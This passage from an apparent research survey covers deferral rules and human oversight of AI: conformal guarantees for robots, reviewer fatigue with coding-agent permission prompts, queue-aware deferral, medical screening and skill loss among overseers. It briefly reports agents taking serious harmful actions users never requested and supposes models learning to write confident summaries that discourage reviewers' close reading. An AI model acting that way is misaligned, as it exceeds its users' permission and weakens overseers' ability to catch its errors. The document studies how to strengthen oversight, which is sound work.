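Nine examples are too few in practice because an unlucky sample could give a bad threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the target so that the promise would hold for 99% of samples of that size. To promise a failure rate of 15%, that means calibrating for about 11%. Each action affects what the robot faces next, so for tasks with several steps they treat the whole sequence as one example and use its lowest score.

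In one of the 2023 experiments, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. KnowNo succeeded in 74% of 50 trials and asked for help on 58% of steps. A simpler method, tuned to plan as well as KnowNo, asked for help on 72% of steps. A robot that never asked succeeded 38% of the time.

These figures all assume that the human answers correctly. In the proof, she chooses the right action if it is in the set and stops the robot if it isn't. Suppose the set contains the right action in 85% of tasks, and in 60% of tasks it contains both the right action and other options. If she picks a wrong option in a tenth of the latter, the success rate falls to 79%. Lowering the threshold to compensate makes the robot ask more often, which gives her more chances to err. Ren and colleagues name human error as a subject for future work. *CoFineLLM*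 (2025) trains the language model so that the robot needs less help, but still relies on the human to select the correct action.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes two further limits. The past examples and the new tasks must be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information, and this fails if users start giving different kinds of instructions. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot that always succeeds on three quarters of its tasks and 40% of the time on the rest meets a target of 85%. Even so, *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) presents KnowNo's approach as a way to limit risk when no independent check exists, as when a robot can't verify which bowl its user means.

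### Promises that allow for a wrong human

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, adapt conformal prediction to a human who may be wrong. A doctor first lists the diagnoses she considers possible, and the machine then removes some and adds others. It makes two promises:

- if her list contains the right diagnosis, the machine removes it with a probability of at most ε;
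- if her list lacks the right diagnosis, the machine adds it with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The best method uses two thresholds on the same score. For example, the machine might keep a diagnosis on a doctor's list if it gives that diagnosis a probability of at least 5%, but add a new one only at 30% or more. The guarantee limits two error rates: how often the machine removes the right diagnosis from lists that contain it (ε), and how often it fails to add it to lists that don't (δ). If the doctor's lists contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time, ε is 5% and δ is 40%, the final lists contain it at least 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 88% of the time.

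The basic version assumes that cases are exchangeable, and this assumption fails if the doctor changes her lists in response to the machine. An online version therefore adjusts a threshold after every case. With ε at 5%, each wrongly removed diagnosis loosens the threshold for her suggestions as much as 19 correctly kept ones tighten it. This controls the error rates over time without assumptions about her behavior. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations in which both sides revise their lists several times.

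These guarantees come closer than KnowNo's to treating the human as a black box, but the online methods need the right answer after every case. The guarantees also cover only the list, so a doctor can still choose the wrong diagnosis when the list contains the right one.

### Narrowing the human's choices

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a system that removes the actions a trained agent rates poorly and requires the human to choose from the rest. People using it don't have to judge when to trust the machine.

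The agent rates actions from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The system adds a small random boost to every rating except the highest, then offers the human every action rated within ε of the best one. When ε is close to 0, she can usually only carry out the agent's choice, and when it is 1, she can choose any action. These extremes amount to the agent and the human working alone, so the best value of ε does at least as well on average as either of them. But the designer still has to find that value, and it isn't guaranteed to do better than both.

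In the experiment, 1,600 people recruited online each played a game about a forest fire ten times, for 16,000 games in all. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the score was higher when fewer tiles caught fire. The agent playing alone did much better than people playing alone.

People using the system at its best setting scored 29.65% better than people without it and 2.31% better than the agent (p = 0.01). Narrowing the choices thus achieved complementarity, which most studies of people working with AI don't find. The lead over the agent is small and may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same games to choose the best setting and measure its advantage.

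Straitouri and colleagues also designed an algorithm to find the best ε with fewer games. It relies on a proven limit on how fast the average score can change as ε changes. With the experiment's settings, this limit is too loose to rule anything out, because a change in ε of 0.01 could alter the score by about 16,000 times the largest possible reward for a single step. The algorithm found the best ε in simulations based on the recorded games, but it used a much smaller limit that the researchers set themselves.

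The paper acknowledges that a toy game may not represent real work. In the game, the agent could see the whole forest, so the player had no private information. The operator of a coding agent, however, may know that every option the agent offers would delete something important. A system that narrows her choices should therefore include a "none of these" option, as KnowNo does.

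## How human review performs in practice

Measurements of human reviewers show that their performance depends heavily on what they are asked to do and how often. Most of the deferral rules and guarantees described so far instead treat the human's error rate as fixed.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study of permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

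Human testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout the session.

Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped. They blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so stopping every command that either the testers or the check blocked would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

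The low rate may be partly because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, and had nothing to lose by approving a deletion. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Unless the command's position was random, testers who reached it after 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic published the study to justify making the automated check the default in its own product.

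The study also provides little evidence about private information. Anyone who read these commands could see that they were dangerous, but nothing in the request to delete `old_runs` shows what is at stake. An automated check with access only to the project would also miss the stakes.

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's single permission requests, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. These rates don't measure how often people catch harmful actions, since someone may reject a harmless plan because she wants a different approach. They do show that the same users who approve nearly every command will object when asked about something they care about and can judge.

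Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips most permission checks.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

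### How many questions are worth asking

In the coding agent example, asking was worthwhile when 6 × catch rate − 8 × false-block rate exceeded the penalty for asking. If nearly all real commands are harmless, the 3% rejection rate is a reasonable estimate of the false-block rate.

| When the agent asks | Catch rate | Gain before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 1.02 − 0.24 = 0.78 |
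| After 50 prompts | 5% | 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 |

Neither request is worth making at the example's original cost of 1. Suppose instead that the cost is 0.5 and the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts. The first request then gains 0.28, and each later one gains slightly less. Compared with never asking, an agent gains 2.9 in total by asking twenty times but loses 3.6 by asking fifty times.

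The example favors the reviewer by assuming that a fifth of commands are harmful. If only 1% were, her false blocks would outweigh the harm she prevented unless each harmful command caused a loss of at least 175, compared with a gain of 10 from a good one. For the tired reviewer, the loss would have to be nearly 600. When harm is rare, asking about every command is therefore justified only if the harm is severe.

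The automated check also needs a low false-block rate, but Anthropic did not publish that rate for the study. At the same 1%, with a loss of 30 per harmful command, a check that catches 89% of harmful commands does more good than harm only if it blocks less than about 2.7% of good ones.

Under the new default, when the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to manual approvals. Requests are therefore rarer, and each one is a sign that something may be wrong, which is when requests are most useful in Tong's model. The study did not test whether people read these requests more carefully.

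### Checking the code and missing the mistake

Permission prompts encourage quick answers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who had more time and more ways to check. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a visible failure and one with a *silent defect*, a mistake that the built-in checks did not detect. Participants were warned that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

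Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They had nearly always done some extra checking.

| What the participant did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
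| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Some participants asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what might be wrong.

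In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Showing a reviewer more evidence therefore helps only if she can interpret it.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. They missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A deferral rule that relied on reviewers' confidence would therefore accept many wrong answers. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect.

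Participants did better in the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. The improvement may also reflect practice, which the study couldn't rule out without a comparison group that received no feedback. Still, the result is a reason to tell reviewers about their mistakes, which a real operator may never discover.

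A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. Success rates also varied by task, from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends on the researchers' choice of defects.

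### Saving attention for later cases

If every request tires the reviewer, a deferral rule has to account for the cases still to come. Suppose that in a session of twenty cases, the model has an 85% chance of being right on each of the first ten and a 60% chance on each of the last ten. The reviewer is right 95% of the time on the first ten cases sent to her and 70% of the time after that.

| Rule | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
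|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 14.5 |
| Defer whenever the human is currently better | 16.5 |
| Keep the first ten and defer the last ten | 18.0 |

The second rule uses her best attention on cases the model would have handled fairly well. Mou and colleagues' rules for experts whose accuracy changes don't solve this problem, because they track a change that happens whether or not the system defers.

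*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a rule that does take later cases into account. It treats the session as a Markov decision process whose state includes the current case and the number of cases deferred to the human so far.

The simulated human first warms up and then tires. In a session of 200 cases with one set of the paper's values, her accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at about 100% after ten deferred cases, falls to 85% after 75 and then approaches 70%. FALCON learns by trial and error when to defer, while the designer sets upper and lower limits on the human's workload. During training, the penalty for deferring rises if the rule defers too much, and a second penalty pushes it to defer more often if it defers too little.

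Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four rules that ignore workload, on four sets of images. They averaged each rule's accuracy over all possible shares of deferred cases. FALCON beat the best of the other rules by 3.0 percentage points on one set and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the rest. In separate tests, they used the first set with patterns of fatigue that FALCON had not specifically trained on. Its lead was 2.5 points when the human stayed accurate and 4.2 points when the human tired quickly.

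All the humans were simulated, but one test used a fatigue curve from real film readers, whose rate of correctly recalling mammography patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON again did best. The model assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session, so it can't be used to schedule breaks.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the same problem for a coding agent's permission requests. A language model and a set of fixed rules scored 125 actions for risk, and the system sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes until she reached her capacity. Each request beyond that lowered her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

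| Requests she can review before tiring | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if she saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action was less safe because the extra requests used up attention she needed for the dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so the table can't show what share of actions is safest to send to real people. Two thirds of the actions in the set needed human review, far more than in ordinary coding. Assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also optimistic, since Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

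### When each request delays the next

Human reviewers can fall behind even if they never tire. In 2023, Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Each post the system sends for review makes the others wait longer, and a harmful post may do most of its damage before anyone reviews it.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out when a language model should pass a question to experts who have a queue. The system should defer if

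expected loss from the model's answer > cost of a review + cost of the delay it adds.

The last term grows with the queue. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. In the final round, when no more questions will arrive, these values give the following thresholds.

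| Questions already waiting | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

With seven questions waiting, the system should accept an answer that is probably wrong, because a review would cause more delay than it is worth. Earlier in the run, the system also has to account for questions still to come, so its threshold is never above 69%, even with an empty queue.

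The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is initially unknown, and the system can estimate it only from deferred questions that experts have answered. The method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate for each level and raises it as evidence arrives. This makes the system defer more often at first, which provides the answers it needs. Over T questions with K levels of confidence, the method's worst-case regret grows roughly like √(KT), and Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

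One study used mathematics and medical questions and measured each model's confidence by how many of its 20 generated answers agreed. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger of the two models was right only 79% of the time. A system that treated the agreement score as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. On the mathematics questions, where agreement predicted accuracy better, the same system worked fairly well.

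Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, take a similar approach to posts, which do harm for as long as they stay visible. Their system estimates the loss that a review could avoid over the post's lifetime and compares it with the delay the review would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts waiting. Borderline posts aren't always the most valuable to review. Reviewing a post gains little if either decision would do little harm. A kind of post that is harmful on average may still be worth reviewing, because it may include many innocent posts that only a person would recognise.

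If posts stay relevant for up to ℓ periods, the worst-case average regret of using only AI or sending every post to humans grows at least in proportion to ℓ. The bound on the new method's regret grows in proportion to √ℓ when the kinds of post are fixed and their average harm is known.

Both queueing models assume that reviewers always find the right answer. A real moderator with a long queue may hurry, which would reduce the value of sending her another post. A designer would then need to set the threshold for deferral even lower than these models imply.

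### Deferral in medical screening

Medical screening offers better evidence for deferral. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that chooses between an existing diagnostic model and the usual clinical process. CoDoC learns from past cases how the model's accuracy compares with clinicians' at each level of the model's confidence (Google DeepMind, 2023). It then defers wherever the clinicians did better. It doesn't retrain the model or look at the scans.

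In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and an arbitrator can settle disagreements. On records from this system, the deferral rule CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% without missing more cases, but only for three of the five commercial models tested.

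*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reviews a simulation on past mammograms in which AI cleared the normal cases, recalled the suspicious ones and left only the moderate-risk ones to radiologists. Compared with radiologists alone, this approach reduced false positives by 25.1% and radiologists' workload by 62.6%, while sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was no worse.

Screening suits deferral partly because radiologists and AI often miss different cancers. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cases in which a survivor had developed cancer in the other breast. Radiologists had found 243 of the cancers on mammograms, and the AI found 271. Of these, 66 were found only by the AI and 38 only by the radiologists, so together they found 309, or 68%. Every patient had cancer, so the study can't show how many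 false alarms would come from following up everything that either flagged. Unlike the radiologists, the people in Anthropic's study caught almost nothing that the automated check missed.

The correct answer also becomes known more often in screening than with permission prompts. Biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes, including some cancers that everyone missed. In tuberculosis programmes, a laboratory test can confirm whether a patient with a suspicious X-ray has the disease. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, computer reading of chest X-rays now has policy endorsement for screening adults, and clinics use it to decide who should have that test. The harder question of whether the patient has the disease is thus deferred to a laboratory rather than a human reader.

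These breast-screening results come from replaying past cases, using the clinicians' original decisions wherever the system deferred. They can't show how a radiologist would perform if she read only cases that were difficult for the system. Having fewer scans to read might leave her more alert, but she would have no easy ones in between. Only a prospective trial, in which clinicians work with the system, can measure both effects.

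### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. The experiments measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), though it usually beat humans alone.

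The average covers a large difference between tasks. Combining humans and AI reduced performance on decision tasks but did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. It also improved performance when humans alone were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone was better.

One likely reason is that people find it hard to know when to overrule a more accurate system. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person overrules it on 15 of them. If she is right on six of those, the AI was right on the other nine, so the pair gets 87 right. To improve the result, she has to be right in more than half the cases where she overrules the AI. A person who is more accurate than the AI overall is more likely to do this.

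In most of these experiments, a person received the AI's advice and made every final decision. But in learning to defer, the human never has to decide whether to trust the machine. The negative average is therefore stronger evidence against giving people advice and letting them decide when to follow it than against systems such as CoDoC.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

Lost skill is harder to restore than alertness, which may return after a night's sleep. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. Their argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice, so she is least prepared for the rare emergency when she has to take over.

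A developer who leaves the coding to an agent may lose the knowledge she needs to judge the code. She also has a weaker sense of what the agent has done so far. Mitchell and colleagues add that if a company trains its models on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the models may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage close reading.

There is still little evidence of lasting skill loss among people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into older automation, studies of chatbot users and developers' own accounts. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study happened within a session, so it could reflect boredom or habit rather than lost skill. In the study of 36 programmers, frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than the others, although a sample that small could easily miss a difference. Skill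 did seem to matter, as beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. If agents do erode expertise, the effect on review could therefore be large.

One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. The 36 programmers improved in the second round, which gives the objection some support, but they had just learned which of their solutions were wrong.

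Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer explanations and logs would help, but point out that reading them takes attention that reviewers already lack. They also argue that better-aligned agents would still need oversight, because training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the people who give those preferences.

Their proposed remedies include changes to the software and to how organisations assign the work.

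| Remedy | With a coding agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to an answer first | The operator says how she would free disk space before she sees the proposed command | Each request takes longer |
| Review work in batches | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Too late for commands that can't be undone |
| Screen requests automatically | A program handles whatever needs no human judgement | It may lack facts that the operator has |
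| Plant known errors | A missed error leads to a break or more training | An employer could use the records to monitor staff |
| Limit time on duty | Operators take breaks and rotate between tasks | Someone else must learn the context |
| Separate the roles | The reviewer gains nothing when a command goes ahead | A second person has to spend time on the task |
| Practise without AI | The operator regularly does the same work herself | Less finished work in the short run |

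Mitchell and colleagues have not tested this programme as a whole, and they acknowledge that users may dislike features that make them think harder. Measures of attention can also mislead. For example, if an engineer flags anyone who approves commands in under two seconds, an operator who knows this could wait three seconds and still not read the commands.

Automatic screening has the most direct support, from the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's study. It also leaves the operator more attention for the requests she still receives. But it gives her less practice at judging commands, so the better it works, the more she needs to practise by doing some of the work herself.
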